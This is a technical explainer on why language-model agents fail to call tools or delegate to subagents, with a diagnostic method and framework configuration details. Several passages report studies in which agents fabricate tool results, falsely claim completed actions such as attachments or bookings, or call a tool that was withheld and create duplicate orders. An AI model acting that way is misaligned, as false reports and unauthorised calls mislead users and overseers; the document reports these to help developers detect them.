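# Why language model agents fail to delegate or call the tools they are expected to use, and how to find the cause

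## How tool calls and delegation work

A language model can only produce text, so it needs other software to look up an order or issue a refund. An *agent* is a language model combined with a program that gives it a task, runs the functions it requests, and returns the results until the model has finished. These functions are called *tools*. In larger systems, one agent, the *coordinator*, divides a task and gives parts of it to other agents. This is called *delegation*. A *subagent* is an agent that the coordinator starts for one part of a task, with its own instructions and context.

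Agents sometimes don't call a tool or delegate when they are expected to. For example, a model with a working search tool may answer from memory, or a coordinator may do a specialist's work itself even though the specialist is available. The cause may be the model, a software setting, a vague tool description, or an instruction elsewhere in the prompt. The developer may also be wrong to expect a tool call for that task.

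Suppose a shop's owners want their customer-service coordinator to send refund requests to a refund subagent. A customer writes that the shop charged her twice for one order. The coordinator apologises and tells her the money will be back in her account within five working days, but the shop's logs show that the refund subagent never started.

### One call from start to finish

The program around the model is the *framework*. Before each turn, it assembles the model's input from the instructions, the conversation so far and a list of *tool definitions*, each with a name, a plain-language description and the format of the arguments. The input doesn't include the tools' code. Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a guide to running open models with the company's Transformers library, calls the names, types and descriptions the "signature" that the model uses to decide whether to call a tool. Anthropic's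 *How tool use works* says Claude models likewise receive the definition and later the result, but never the implementation. A working refund function can therefore go unused if its description reads "handles type-2 ledger events", which doesn't mention refunds.

At this stage the input is still a set of structured messages, but a model reads only a single sequence of tokens. The *chat template* converts the messages and tool definitions into one continuous text, with special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins. These markers differ from model to model. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* notes that Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B expect different markers despite sharing a base model, and warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. A template error changes what the model reads even though the developer's own code looks correct.

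Then the model chooses. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, state the choice formally. At step $t$ the model picks an action

$$a_t \in (\mathcal{D} \times \mathcal{U}) \cup \{\text{Finish}(y)\}$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of available tools, $\mathcal{U}$ the set of valid arguments, and $\text{Finish}(y)$ means stopping with the answer $y$. The model draws the action from a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, m_t)$, which depends on its trained weights $\theta$, on the history of the task $h_t$ and on whatever memory $m_t$ the agent keeps. In this formulation, finishing is an option at every step. The coordinator in the shop always has a plain reply open to it, and a plain reply is also the one action that needs no special format.

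To use a tool, the model writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names the tool and its arguments. In an example from Hugging Face's guide, a small open model reads the definition of a weather function and a question about the temperature in Paris. It then writes an opening marker, `{"arguments": {"location": "Paris, France", "unit": "celsius"}, "name": "get_current_temperature"}`, and a closing marker. The model added France and Celsius, which the user had not mentioned. At this point the call is only text, and the function has not run.

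The *parser* finds tool calls in the model's output. It is usually part of the *serving software*, the program that runs the model's weights. *Tool Calling*, the documentation for the popular open-source server vLLM, explains that in "auto" mode the model can choose whether to call a tool and generates text freely. The parser then extracts any calls from the raw text, so their arguments may be malformed. In "required" mode, and when the developer names a specific function, the server restricts the model's output so that it must contain a valid call. vLLM guarantees that software can read this call, but explicitly does not guarantee that the call is a good one. Developers must also choose the parser that suits their model, because the formats vary widely. Some models wrap a call in tags, others write a Python list, and the Llama 3.2 models put no special marker around their Python-style calls.

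In Anthropic's interface, a response that contains a tool call has the stop reason `tool_use`. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* specifies that each call has an identifier, a tool name and an input. The developer's program runs the function and sends a new request with the earlier messages, the model's response and the result, which the identifier links to its call. In the Paris example, the result is the string "22", and the model then tells the user that the temperature is 22°C. The cycle repeats until a response has a different stop reason. The model may have finished its answer, refused or reached its token limit, so an agent that stops without calling a tool has not necessarily settled on an answer.

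### Delegation as a tool call

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegation involves giving someone responsibility and authority and holding them accountable for the outcome, as well as splitting up a task. Current frameworks implement much less than this. In the Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents on Claude, the coordinator starts a subagent by calling the Agent tool. Each subagent has a description, and Claude compares the task with these descriptions to decide whether to call the tool and which subagent to request. In the shop, the missing call would have named the refund subagent and included a short prompt such as "Customer reports a double charge on order 5518; check and refund."

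That prompt contains everything the coordinator passes on. An ordinary subagent starts with a fresh context that doesn't include the customer's messages, so if the coordinator leaves out the order number, the refund subagent won't have it. The subagent works on its own and returns only its final report. By default it runs in the background and the report arrives in a later turn, although Claude waits if its next action needs the report. A quick reply to the customer is therefore weak evidence that the coordinator didn't delegate. The message log is better evidence, because a real delegation appears there as a tool call named "Agent" (or "Task" in older versions). A message telling the customer that her case has been passed on is not proof that the coordinator delegated it.

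OpenAI offers a version of delegation that its own servers orchestrate. According to OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, the model starts a subagent with an action called `spawn_agent`, which the developer's program neither runs nor returns a result for. The action appears in the output under a different type from ordinary function calls, so searching the logs only for function calls would miss every delegation.

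A *handoff* transfers control of the conversation to another agent. OpenAI's *Handoffs* gives an example from the company's Agents SDK in which the model has a tool named `transfer_to_refund_agent`. When the model calls this tool, the refund agent takes over and by default receives the whole conversation. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* frames the design choice as which agent owns the reply. After a handoff, the specialist answers the customer, whereas a coordinator that uses a specialist as a tool answers the customer itself. In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), the model similarly calls `transfer_to_agent` with the target agent's name, and the framework switches execution to that agent. A handoff mostly removes the risk that the specialist starts work without the facts, but it is still a tool call, and the model can fail to make it in the same ways as any other.

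With fixed routing, the model does not make this choice. ADK also provides workflow agents, such as one that runs its sub-agents in the order the developer listed them. Microsoft built *Conductor*, a tool for workflows of this type, on the argument that letting a model plan the route suits exploratory tasks but adds cost, delay and unpredictability when the structure is known in advance. The shop could put a refund form on its website and use a few lines of code to start the refund agent whenever a customer submits one. If the refund agent then failed to run, the fault would be in the code rather than in a model's decision.

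### Six visible failures

When the model can choose whether to call a tool or delegate, engineers can use its raw, unparsed output to distinguish failures that can look identical on the customer's screen.

| Failure | In the shop |
|---|---|
| Omitted call | The coordinator answers the customer, and its raw output contains no attempt at a call. |
| Call written as text | The coordinator writes the call into its ordinary reply, as a block of JSON for instance, and nothing runs. |
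| Malformed call | The coordinator attempts a call, but the arguments break the required format. |
| Wrong tool | The coordinator looks up the order and stops there, or starts some other subagent. |
| Call made but lost | The raw output contains a correct call, but the parser misses it, the framework fails to run it, or the result never returns. |
| Unneeded call | A customer asks about opening hours, and the coordinator starts the refund subagent. |

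A coordinator can easily delegate to the wrong subagent by accident. In Anthropic's SDK, if it calls the Agent tool without naming a subagent, the task goes to a built-in general-purpose one. The log then shows a delegation even though the intended subagent, such as a refund specialist, has not seen the case.

Published taxonomies classify these failures differently, mostly because they are designed to score models. *ToolFailBench* (2026), a benchmark for tool-use failures, labels any response without a valid executed call "Tool-Skip". That is reasonable for a leaderboard, but the label covers omitted calls, calls written as text, malformed calls and some lost calls, and a developer would need to check a different part of the system for each. The benchmark does distinguish two later errors: the model calls the tool but ignores the data it gets back, or it adds invented data of its own. It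 also includes control tasks that need no tool, because otherwise a model that called tools constantly would look flawless. ToolScan, a 2024 scheme summarised in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), has seven error types. One is making too few calls, and the other six concern calls that the model did make, with problems such as wrong argument names, invented function names and needless repeats.

Agents can omit calls in different ways. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) distinguishes an agent that answers directly from one that handles only part of the request, such as changing a customer's address but not issuing the refund they also asked for. It also describes "phantom usage", where the agent claims in its reasoning to be using a tool but generates no call. The table above counts phantom usage as an omitted call because there is no call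 for a parser to find. It is easy to miss, since anyone who skims the transcript will think the tool ran.

### Four competing explanations

The coordinator may have answered the customer itself because of a *configuration fault*, a cause that lies in the software, settings, descriptions or prompts and that a developer can remove without changing the model. For example, the tool may not have been available. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports a test in which the researchers withheld a car's refuelling function from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, while the user asked it to fill the tank and start the engine. The model started the engine without refusing to refuel the car or saying that it could not. A developer who saw only that transcript and believed that the function was available would conclude that the model had ignored half of the request.

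The model may also have a *default tendency* to call tools or delegate more or less readily when its instructions leave the choice open. This tendency differs between models, and vendors treat it as adjustable. Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 5 delegates to subagents more readily than earlier models did. OpenAI suggests one developer message that forbids subagents unless the user asks for them, and another that encourages the model to use them whenever parallel work would materially help. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long and realistic tasks, found that models sometimes fail to make full use of the available tools unless the instructions spell out how and when to use them. This finding comes from case studies, without a measured rate.

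An *instruction-following limit* is a stronger claim, because it means that the failure persists even though the instruction is clear, present and unopposed, and the call is technically possible. The claim belongs late in a diagnosis because each of those conditions needs checking first. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* describes a related limit in the opposite direction, where a model makes a call it should not. The researchers withheld the order-placing function from xLAM-2-8b, a small model specialised in tool calls. The model called it anyway, with fully correct arguments, even though its input included the list of permitted tools. When they restored the function a turn later, the model called it again and created a duplicate order. Of 78 failures of this type that they audited, 92.3% involved a call to the missing function.

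Fourth, the model may have been right and the expectation mistaken. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* advises against delegating small tasks, edits to the same file, and work in which each step needs the full output of the one before. Tomašev and colleagues likewise include doing the task alone among a delegating agent's options, each with its own expected cost. Xu and colleagues include costs in the objective for training an agent, $\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{task}} - \lambda \cdot \text{Cost}]$, where $R_{\text{task}}$ is the reward for the task and $\lambda$ sets the weight of costs such as delay and fees. When $\lambda$ is above zero, a call that adds cost without adding reward lowers the value of this objective.

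Whether a tool call is useful depends on the model as well as the task, since a weaker model may need a calculator for multiplication that a stronger one does reliably without it. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) therefore defined necessity separately for each model and compared it with what the model did. Depending on the model, behavior did not match need on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions and 30.8% to 41.8% of questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. Those figures combine missed and unnecessary calls, so they do not measure how often models fail to call. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found both kinds of error in GPT-5.5. It also found that several models used a calculator on nearly every problem in a synthetic arithmetic set, including problems where it did harm. Models are therefore poor judges of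 when they need a tool, but developers are also wrong to count every absent call as a failure.

Any of the four explanations could account for the model's reply to the shop's customer, who would read the same sentence in each case. The framework may have left the Agent tool out of the model's input. The prompt may have only listed a refund subagent as available, and the model may tend to answer by itself. The prompt may have included an explicit instruction to delegate that the model failed to follow. Or the order record in the conversation may have shown that the payment system had already reversed the second charge, in which case the promise of five working days was accurate and there was nothing to delegate.

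The reply alone cannot show why an agent did not delegate or call a tool, because an observer sees $\text{Finish}(y)$ whatever the cause. A configuration fault can change the history $h_t$ on which the model acted, or drop a call after the model has written it, so that a different action looks like $\text{Finish}(y)$. A tendency or a limit lies in the model's weights $\theta$. If the expectation was mistaken, the problem is only in the standard used to judge the action.

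When a developer runs Opus 5 with the system prompt that comes with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the software adds a line telling the model not to call the Agent tool unless someone asks it to. With a custom prompt, the line is absent. The same model, given the same task, may therefore delegate freely in one deployment and hardly at all in the other. Checking the tool list would not reveal the cause, because the Agent tool is available in both. A developer could easily conclude that Opus 5 is reluctant to delegate, when its tendency is the opposite.

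## Finding the stage at which the call was lost

A tool call passes through several pieces of software between the model and the tool, and most of them keep a record. Before asking why the shop's refund subagent never started, a developer can use these records to find out how far the call got.

A developer can find the stage at which the call was lost using six records from the failed turn. The records must come from the agent that should have made the call, which can be hard to identify in a large system (see "Tracing failures that arise between agents"). The developer reads them in order and stops at the first gap.

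| Record | What to look for | What an absence implies |
|---|---|---|
| Final rendered input | The tool's definition and any instruction to use it, in the exact text the model received | The framework or the chat template dropped them. |
| Raw output | Any attempt at a call | The model omitted the call, for reasons still unknown. |
| Stop reason | The code for a tool call | The model wrote no call, the output ended early, or the parser found nothing. |
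| Parsed call | A structured call with a tool name and arguments | If the raw output contains an attempt, the parser missed or rejected it. |
| Execution event | A log entry from the function or subagent itself | The framework had a call and did not run it. |
| Returned result | A result with the call's identifier, in the model's next input | The tool may have run, but the model continued without its result. |

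The order matters because a call lost at one stage usually leaves the later records empty too. For example, the list of parsed calls may be empty because the model didn't write a call or because the parser missed it, and only the raw output can distinguish the two.

### Reading the records

A developer who runs an open model can get the first two records directly, as MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, shows in a guide for its M2 model. A script applies the chat template and outputs text instead of tokens, which gives the exact input. It then sends that text to the server's plain completion endpoint, which returns the model's output before any parser processes it. If this output contains a call and the ordinary chat endpoint returns none, the parser probably lost the call. The two requests may produce different text when the temperature, which controls randomness, is above zero, so the comparison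 needs to be repeated a few times.

With a hosted model, the vendor renders the input and parses the output on its own servers. The developer sees only the request and a structured response, so they can't always tell whether the model omitted a call or the vendor's parser missed it. Records of the later stages are easier to collect. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has fields for the model's messages, its stop reason, and each tool call and its result, linked by a shared identifier. These fields hold structured messages, so a developer who wants the rendered text and the raw output must save them separately.

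The stop reason can quickly rule out some explanations. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values for Claude models, including `tool_use`, `end_turn` for a completed response, and `max_tokens` for a response that reached its length limit, sometimes partway through a tool call. Someone who saw only the incomplete arguments might blame the model for a malformed call, when the remedy is to raise the limit and retry.

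When a response ends normally without a tool call, the fault may still lie outside the model. Claude sometimes returns an empty response with `end_turn` because the developer's program adds text after each tool result. The history then shows user text after every result, and Claude follows the pattern by ending its turn. With Kimi K2, an open model, some responses ended with `stop` when a call was expected, and vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traced these to a fault involving the chat template.

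The best execution event for a delegation is a message from the subagent. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, messages from inside a subagent carry the identifier of the call that started it. The Agent tool also returns a status, which is `async_launched` when the subagent runs in the background or `completed` when Claude waited for it. If too many subagents are already running, the tool instead returns "Concurrent subagent limit reached". A developer who counted only calls to the Agent tool would record this as a successful delegation, even though the framework rejected the call.

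A tool call may have no result because it is still waiting to run, even though nothing has failed. When Claude requests a tool that Anthropic runs and a tool that the developer runs in the same response, Anthropic's servers hold back their own tool until the developer's results arrive.

The content of a result needs checking as well as its presence. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examined what agents do when a tool breaks. Between 10% and 25% of the time, depending on the prompt, the agent gave a value that the tool had never returned or made up an excuse for not giving one. An explicit failure signal in the tool's response mattered most, and agents that received one reported the failure honestly. One extra sentence in the prompt, naming a failure state, also cut dishonest answers about tenfold. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) places the error at the same point, when the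 agent first receives faulty data and accepts it, before any retry. In the shop, a refund subagent that received an empty but apparently successful response could report a refund that never happened, even though the coordinator had delegated correctly.

### Why the agent's own account is not evidence

The coordinator may write that it has passed the case to the refund team even if it never made the call, so its statement doesn't prove that the call was made. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in business software, applies the term "action hallucination" when an agent claims an action that doesn't appear in the trace, the step-by-step record of the run.

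Agents often claim to have completed tasks that they haven't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared what agents said they had completed with the actual state of the environment in two benchmarks. The rate of false success ranged from 13% to 89% across models. In τ²-bench, a customer-service simulation, the rate was 44–52% where the agent alone controlled the environment and 3% where an independent process could verify its actions.

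Asking a second language model to read the transcript helps only partly. In AppWorld, another of the benchmarks, agents read the state of the environment without changing it and then claimed success, and the judging models treated longer and more complex sequences of actions as signs of completion. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* found that two judges agreed only moderately on how an agent had behaved, with a κ of 0.58 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Their agreement rose to 0.91 when they compared the answer with a known truth.

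Judges do better when they can see the tool calls. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that its judge could generally spot false claims of success by checking them against the calls. One agent said in an email that it had attached a handbook, but the call that sent the email contained no attachment. Another agent added both flights to a real calendar and told the user that the booking was complete, but it had never confirmed the booking. A check that only looked for whether some tool had run would have passed the second agent, because it did create the calendar entries.

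The surrounding software can also produce a false claim. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 wrong answers from proprietary models in runs without a tool call. In 462 of them, the model had written an action and a final answer in the same output. The framework set no marker to stop the model after the action, and the parser gave priority to the final answer, so the episode ended before the tool could run. The answer contained the tool result the model had predicted. Someone reading only the parsed record would have classified all 462 as omitted calls, although each raw output contained an attempted call.

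### A delegation that became text

Saved records sometimes narrow down where a call was lost without identifying the exact stage. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated company with 11 agents in six departments. Each agent has a limited set of tools and delegates by calling a tool named after the colleague it needs. One task, run with MiniMax-M2.7, consisted of three approval reviews in sequence. In the first, the agent playing a test engineer delegated properly to the procurement specialist. The trace contains a structured call and events marking the start and end of the delegation.

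In the second review, a different agent, the change engineer, had to consult the finance and procurement specialists. It wrote that it would start both approvals at the same time, then produced a block of tagged text naming the finance specialist's tool. The list of parsed calls was empty, the stop reason was `stop`, and no delegation began. The trace for this review has six events, all from the change engineer. The benchmark recorded the tagged text as the agent's final output, marked the review as failed and skipped the third review.

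The block that Yu and colleagues call a "pseudo tool call" may have been a real call that the parser missed. According to MiniMax's guide, the M2 model normally writes tool calls in the same tags, and MiniMax kept the syntax for M2.5. The M2 parser in vLLM searches for these tags and turns each inner block into a structured call. If the parser had missed a real call from M2.7, the trace would have looked the same, so the trace doesn't establish their conclusion that the model imitated a call in text instead of making one.

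The first review gives some reason to blame the model, because the software evidently could read at least one of its calls. But the second response attempted two delegations at once, and a parser that can handle one call might fail on two. The settings may also have contributed, since Yu and colleagues ran the model at temperature 0 and MiniMax recommends 1.0. Some models also write calls as text when a developer disables their thinking mode, a fault that belongs under "Testing the software that serves the model".

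MiniMax's guide includes a short parsing function that could settle this by finding complete blocks and returning the calls inside them. If it extracted two valid calls from the full raw response, the serving software lost them. If it returned nothing, the model probably left the block incomplete or malformed. The excerpt printed in the paper breaks off inside the first call, so the case could be either a call written as text or a call made but lost.

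### From one trace to a rate

A single trace locates a single failure. To learn which stage loses the most calls, a developer needs rates over many runs. Each stage depends on the one before it, so the probability that an expected call completes is a product of conditional probabilities:

$$P(\text{completed}) = P(O)\,P(A \mid O)\,P(S \mid A)\,P(E \mid S)\,P(R \mid E)$$

Here $O$ means the input offers the tool, $A$ means the model attempts the call, $S$ means the parser produces a structured call, $E$ means the framework executes it, and $R$ means the result returns to the model. Each event can happen only if all the earlier ones have. The stop reason only helps explain a loss at another stage, so it has no factor of its own.

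Take 0.99, 0.80, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 as illustrative values:

$$0.99 \times 0.80 \times 0.97 \times 0.98 \times 0.99 \approx 0.745$$

About 74.5% of expected calls complete. If a task needs five calls, each depending on the last and having this same chance of success, the task has a $0.745^5 \approx 23\%$ chance of completing all five.

Out of 1,000 expected calls, the framework would offer the tool for 990, the model would attempt 792, the parser would read 768, the framework would execute 753, and 745 results would come back. Of the 255 lost calls, 198 would be lost because the model didn't attempt them. Tasks that need five calls would succeed 70% of the time if the model always attempted the call, with the software unchanged, but only 33% of the time if the developer perfected the software and left the attempt rate at 80%. An attempt rate of 80% doesn't show that the model is the cause,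 because a vague description or a conflicting instruction can also lower it.

Each stage's success rate should be calculated from the calls that reached that stage. The framework ran 98% of the calls that reached it, but dividing the 753 executed calls by 1,000 would suggest that execution fails a quarter of the time. Raising the per-call success rate to the fifth power also assumes that the five calls in a task fail independently and at the same rate. If a framework drops a tool for an entire run, all five calls fail together. When failures cluster like this, the same average failure rate per call affects fewer runs, so more than 23% of tasks would succeed.

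The product covers only the calls that a developer expected. To take unneeded calls into account as well, engineers use three measures:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

$TP$ is the number of expected calls the model made, $FN$ the number it failed to make, and $FP$ the number of unexpected calls it made. *Call recall* is the share of expected calls that the model made, and *call precision* is the share of the model's calls that were expected. $F_1$ is their harmonic mean, so it is high only when both are high.

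Suppose 60 of the shop's 200 conversations should reach the refund subagent. The coordinator starts it in 45 of those and in 5 others, so recall is 75%, precision is 90% and $F_1$ is about 0.82. The owners then add "always delegate" to the prompt, and the coordinator starts the subagent in all 200 conversations. Recall rises to 100%, but precision falls to 30% and $F_1$ to about 0.46.

It helps to compute recall twice, once for attempts in the raw output and once for completed calls, because the difference is the share of expected calls that the model attempted but the software lost. Both figures depend on a list of expected calls, which can be debatable. Yu and colleagues compare each run with a reference sequence of steps, and they report agents that failed to hand over email and calendar work to a collaboration specialist. The tasks included a request for the handover, but the agents had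 email and calendar tools themselves, and their system prompt instructed them to "prioritize completing tasks independently". A different reference sequence could change the agents' recall even if their behavior stayed the same.

### A count of failures by stage

*When Agents Fail to Act* (Huang, Malwe and Wang, 2026) sorted failures in this way for a three-agent system that reconciles invoices. An email agent reads scanned documents with a text-recognition tool, a data agent queries and updates a database, and a reconciliation agent coordinates the work and makes the final decision. The researchers built 1,980 synthetic test instances, half with images and half with text only, and ran each model at temperature 0 with fixed prompts.

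The scheme has four error types for each of the three tools, or twelve categories in total. A tool is "not initialized" if the agent never properly invokes it. The other three types are wrong arguments, an error while the tool runs, and an output that causes the task to fail later. The published counts add up to one error per failed instance, so readers can calculate the share of each model's failures that were "not initialized" errors.

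| Model | Success rate | Failed instances | Tool not initialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.9% | 1,704 | 1,644 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.3% | 845 | 821 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96.6% | 67 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.1% | 97 | 97 |
| Functionary small (8B) | 7.5% | 1,832 | 1,684 |
| Functionary medium (70B) | 53.2% | 927 | 895 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 85.7% | 284 | 189 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

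The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. OpenAI's other models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet all scored between 97.8% and 99.5%. Among the open models, nearly all failures happened before a tool started, and wrong arguments were comparatively rare.

"Not initialized" still covers both omitted and malformed calls, which need different fixes. Huang and colleagues inspected 200 random failures from the logs of the two smallest Qwen models and the small Functionary model. In about 68% of them, the agent had omitted the call. The 7B model, for instance, sometimes answered a request for a database query with a sentence beginning "Based on the invoice information provided" and a payment amount. In the other 32% or so, the agent attempted a call but used a wrong name such as `database_query` for `db_query_tool`, wrote invalid JSON, or invented parameters. Omissions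 made up about 89% of the 3B model's sampled failures, while 45% of the small Functionary model's were malformed calls.

Huang and colleagues attribute the omissions to "inadequate procedural reasoning", meaning that the model works out the task in principle but omits the step that would carry it out. Their counts are much better evidence for the pattern than for this cause, because they never varied a prompt or a chat template and so can't separate a model that reasons badly from one that received a badly rendered list of tools. They say their sample came from execution logs, but not whether the logs preserve the text from before parsing. All the open models ran on one server program, Ollama, with their weights compressed to 4 bits. The proprietary models ran on their vendors' servers, so the comparison between open and proprietary models is also a comparison between two ways of serving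 them.

Weak reasoning is a poor explanation for several of the results. The 72B model did worse than the 32B model from the same family, and in all 97 of its failures the tool never started. Huang and colleagues suggest "task-specific capacity limits", but that hardly explains why the larger model did worse. The small Functionary model, which specialises in function calling, scored only 7.5%, far below a general model of similar size. A template or parser that didn't suit its format could produce such a score, although nobody tested this. The 7B model's success rate also ranged from 49.3% to 58.5% across three machines, even though a different graphics card doesn't change how well a model reasons.

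The two models mostly failed to start different tools. On the 990 tasks with images, the 3B model has no recorded failures to start the text-recognition tool and 881 failures to start the database update. The 7B model failed to start text recognition 369 times and the update 30 times. If the cause were a general weakness in reasoning, we would not expect the larger model to fail at a step that the smaller one managed. Different agents use these tools, with different instructions, and either the instructions or the tool definitions could have affected one model more than the other.

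Other experiments show that scores for Qwen2.5 models can depend heavily on the interface. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* found that the 14B model issued tool calls in 61% of runs when it had to write actions as text, and in 93.5% when it used its native function-calling interface. *FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse with the 72B model on simulated retail customer service, where it completed 19.65% of tasks with function calling and 43.47% with ReAct, a method in which the model alternates written reasoning with actions. The sizes of the two effects aren't comparable, because the first study counted calls and the second counted completed tasks.

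Huang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so their scores are out of date, as is the advice to treat 14 billion parameters as the minimum for production use. Their finding that most failures happened before any tool ran is still a good reason to keep the raw output. Testing whether reasoning was the cause would require keeping the same weights and changing the template, the precision and the prompts one at a time.

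## Checking that the framework offered the tool or subagent

If the model's input doesn't contain a tool, no wording in the prompt can make the model call it. The shop's refund subagent may have a file on disk but still be unavailable to the coordinator, because the framework skipped the file, a rule blocked the subagent, or a limit stopped the coordinator from delegating. The coordinator then answers the customer using its remaining tools.

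A framework can also offer a tool but refuse the call, in which case the log shows the attempt and usually an error. If the framework did not offer the tool, the log may show neither. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* warns that if a developer leaves a tool off a subagent's list, Claude works without it and no error appears.

### Registration and permission

The simplest fault is an unregistered tool. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) draws on bug reports, including one from smolagents, Hugging Face's agent library. In that report, a coordinator couldn't start the agents it managed because the library hadn't registered them as tools. *A Tour of the Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (Microsoft, 2026) explains that in Microsoft's Agent Framework, the developer declares the agents and the directed links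 between them, and the framework creates the handoff tools. A developer who declared the coordinator and the refund agent but forgot the link between them would presumably get no handoff tool. Docker's *Handoff Tool* describes another restriction, that an agent can hand off only to agents in the same configuration file.

In Anthropic's Agent SDK, an agent's `tools` list determines which tools it has, so an agent whose list omits the Agent tool can't use it to start subagents. The `allowedTools` setting, which is easy to confuse with `tools`, only approves calls in advance. In March 2026, Anthropic still told developers that `allowedTools` had to include Agent, but under the current permission rules the Agent tool runs whether or not it is listed there. Adding it does no harm but is unlikely to fix a missing delegation. Some other products still require Agent in the tool allowlist, including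 Qoder, a coding agent whose SDK uses the same setting names.

When Claude requests a tool, Claude Code checks the call in a fixed order: hooks (scripts that the developer supplies), deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode, allow rules, and a callback function in the developer's program. A matching deny rule blocks the call even if a hook approved it or the permission mode approves almost everything else. A deny rule for `Agent` stops all delegation, while one for `Agent(refund-specialist)` stops delegation to only that subagent.

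In the SDK's default mode, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval and doesn't get it. If the shop's refund tool needs approval, it would work in tests where an employee clicks "approve" but fail overnight when the agent runs unattended. Claude Code also has a setting that denies such calls instead of waiting for an answer and lets the turn continue, so the customer may still receive a fluent reply after the refund call is denied. In Snowflake's agent SDK, a call that needs a permission check also fails if the developer hasn't supplied a callback, according to Snowflake's *Handle approvals and user input*.

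A rule can also block more tools than its author intended. Claude Code names external tools after the server that provides them, with double underscores as separators. A rule that withholds the server `reports` from a subagent therefore also withholds every tool from a server called `reports__v2`, because the names of both servers' tools begin with the same characters.

### Definitions that never load

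Developers can define a Claude Code subagent in a text file with a header for its name, description and settings. Several small errors in this file can remove the subagent or change what it does, and Anthropic documents how Claude Code handles each one.

| Error | What Claude Code does | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The header has no name, or doesn't start on the first line | Treats the file as documentation and skips it | Inspect the file |
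| The name starts with a hyphen, contains a colon or exceeds 256 characters | Skips the file | Debug log |
| The header has a name but no description | Skips the file | Debug log |
| The header isn't valid YAML, the format it uses | Skips the file | Debug log, or the `claude plugin validate` command |
| The developer misspelled a setting | Loads the subagent and ignores the setting | Debug log, in recent versions |
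| Two files in one directory use the same name | Loads only one | The `/doctor` command |

The log exists only if the developer started Claude Code with the `--debug` option, so most of these errors are easy to miss in an ordinary session.

A subagent may also be missing because its file was added after the session started. In March 2026, Claude Code loaded subagent files only at startup, so developers had to restart the session after adding one. It now watches the subagent directories and picks up changes within a few seconds. But it watches only directories that existed when the session began, so the first subagent file in a new project still requires a restart. Anthropic calls this the most common reason that a definition never appears. Changes in directories added from outside the project also require a restart.

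When subagent definitions in different places share a name, Claude Code may load one the developer didn't intend. A definition in the developer's code overrides a file with the same name, and among nested project directories, Claude Code uses the file closest to the working directory. If the shop has an old `refund-specialist` in a subdirectory, starting the agent from there loads the old version. The coordinator may then delegate to a subagent with outdated instructions, or not delegate at all because the old description doesn't mention double charges. A developer might miss the problem by checking only the newer file, which has no errors.

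Other frameworks have their own naming rules. In smolagents, an agent fails to initialize if its name contains a space, because names must be valid Python identifiers.

Claude Code shows a warning when the combined descriptions of custom subagents exceed 15,000 tokens, but it still loads all the definitions. A long list may still make it harder for the model to choose, which "Testing the descriptions and the number of tools" covers. Claude Code does limit *skills*, which are reusable instructions that a developer can preload into a subagent. It preloads only the first 32 on the list, though the subagent can load the others itself.

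### Limits on nested delegation

Whether a subagent can start its own subagents changed repeatedly during 2026. In March, Anthropic's documentation ruled it out. In June, Anthropic (2026) introduced nesting in Claude Code 2.1.172, up to five levels deep. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026) reported that the July release turned nesting off by default. The current default allows three layers of subagents below the main conversation.

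Suppose the shop's refund subagent passed suspicious cases to a fraud-check subagent. This could have worked in June and stopped in July with the same prompts and model. At the depth limit, Claude Code now withholds the Agent tool from an ordinary subagent, which does the work itself and returns a single summary. In the transcript, this looks the same as a model that had the tool but didn't use it. Before attributing the failure to the model, a developer should check the installed version of Claude Code and the value of `CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_SUBAGENT_SPAWN_DEPTH`.

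A *fork*, a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation, keeps the Agent tool in its list, but calling it returns an error. Claude Code also refuses to start more subagents when a query reaches its budget, and returns the message "Budget limit reached".

### What the receiving agent inherits

Even after the coordinator delegates a task, the subagent can fail because it lacks something it needs. An ordinary Claude subagent starts with a fresh context that doesn't include the coordinator's system prompt or conversation. If the shop wrote "always check the payment ledger before refunding" only in that prompt, the refund subagent never receives the rule. Most subagents receive the project's shared instruction file, CLAUDE.md, but the built-in Explore and Plan subagents start without it.

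Tools don't always carry over to subagents either. Claude Code runs subagents in the background by default, and it removes most built-in tools outside a fixed list from background subagents, even tools that the developer named in the subagent's definition. Tools from external servers stay available. Claude Code reports no error unless the subagent would have no tools left.

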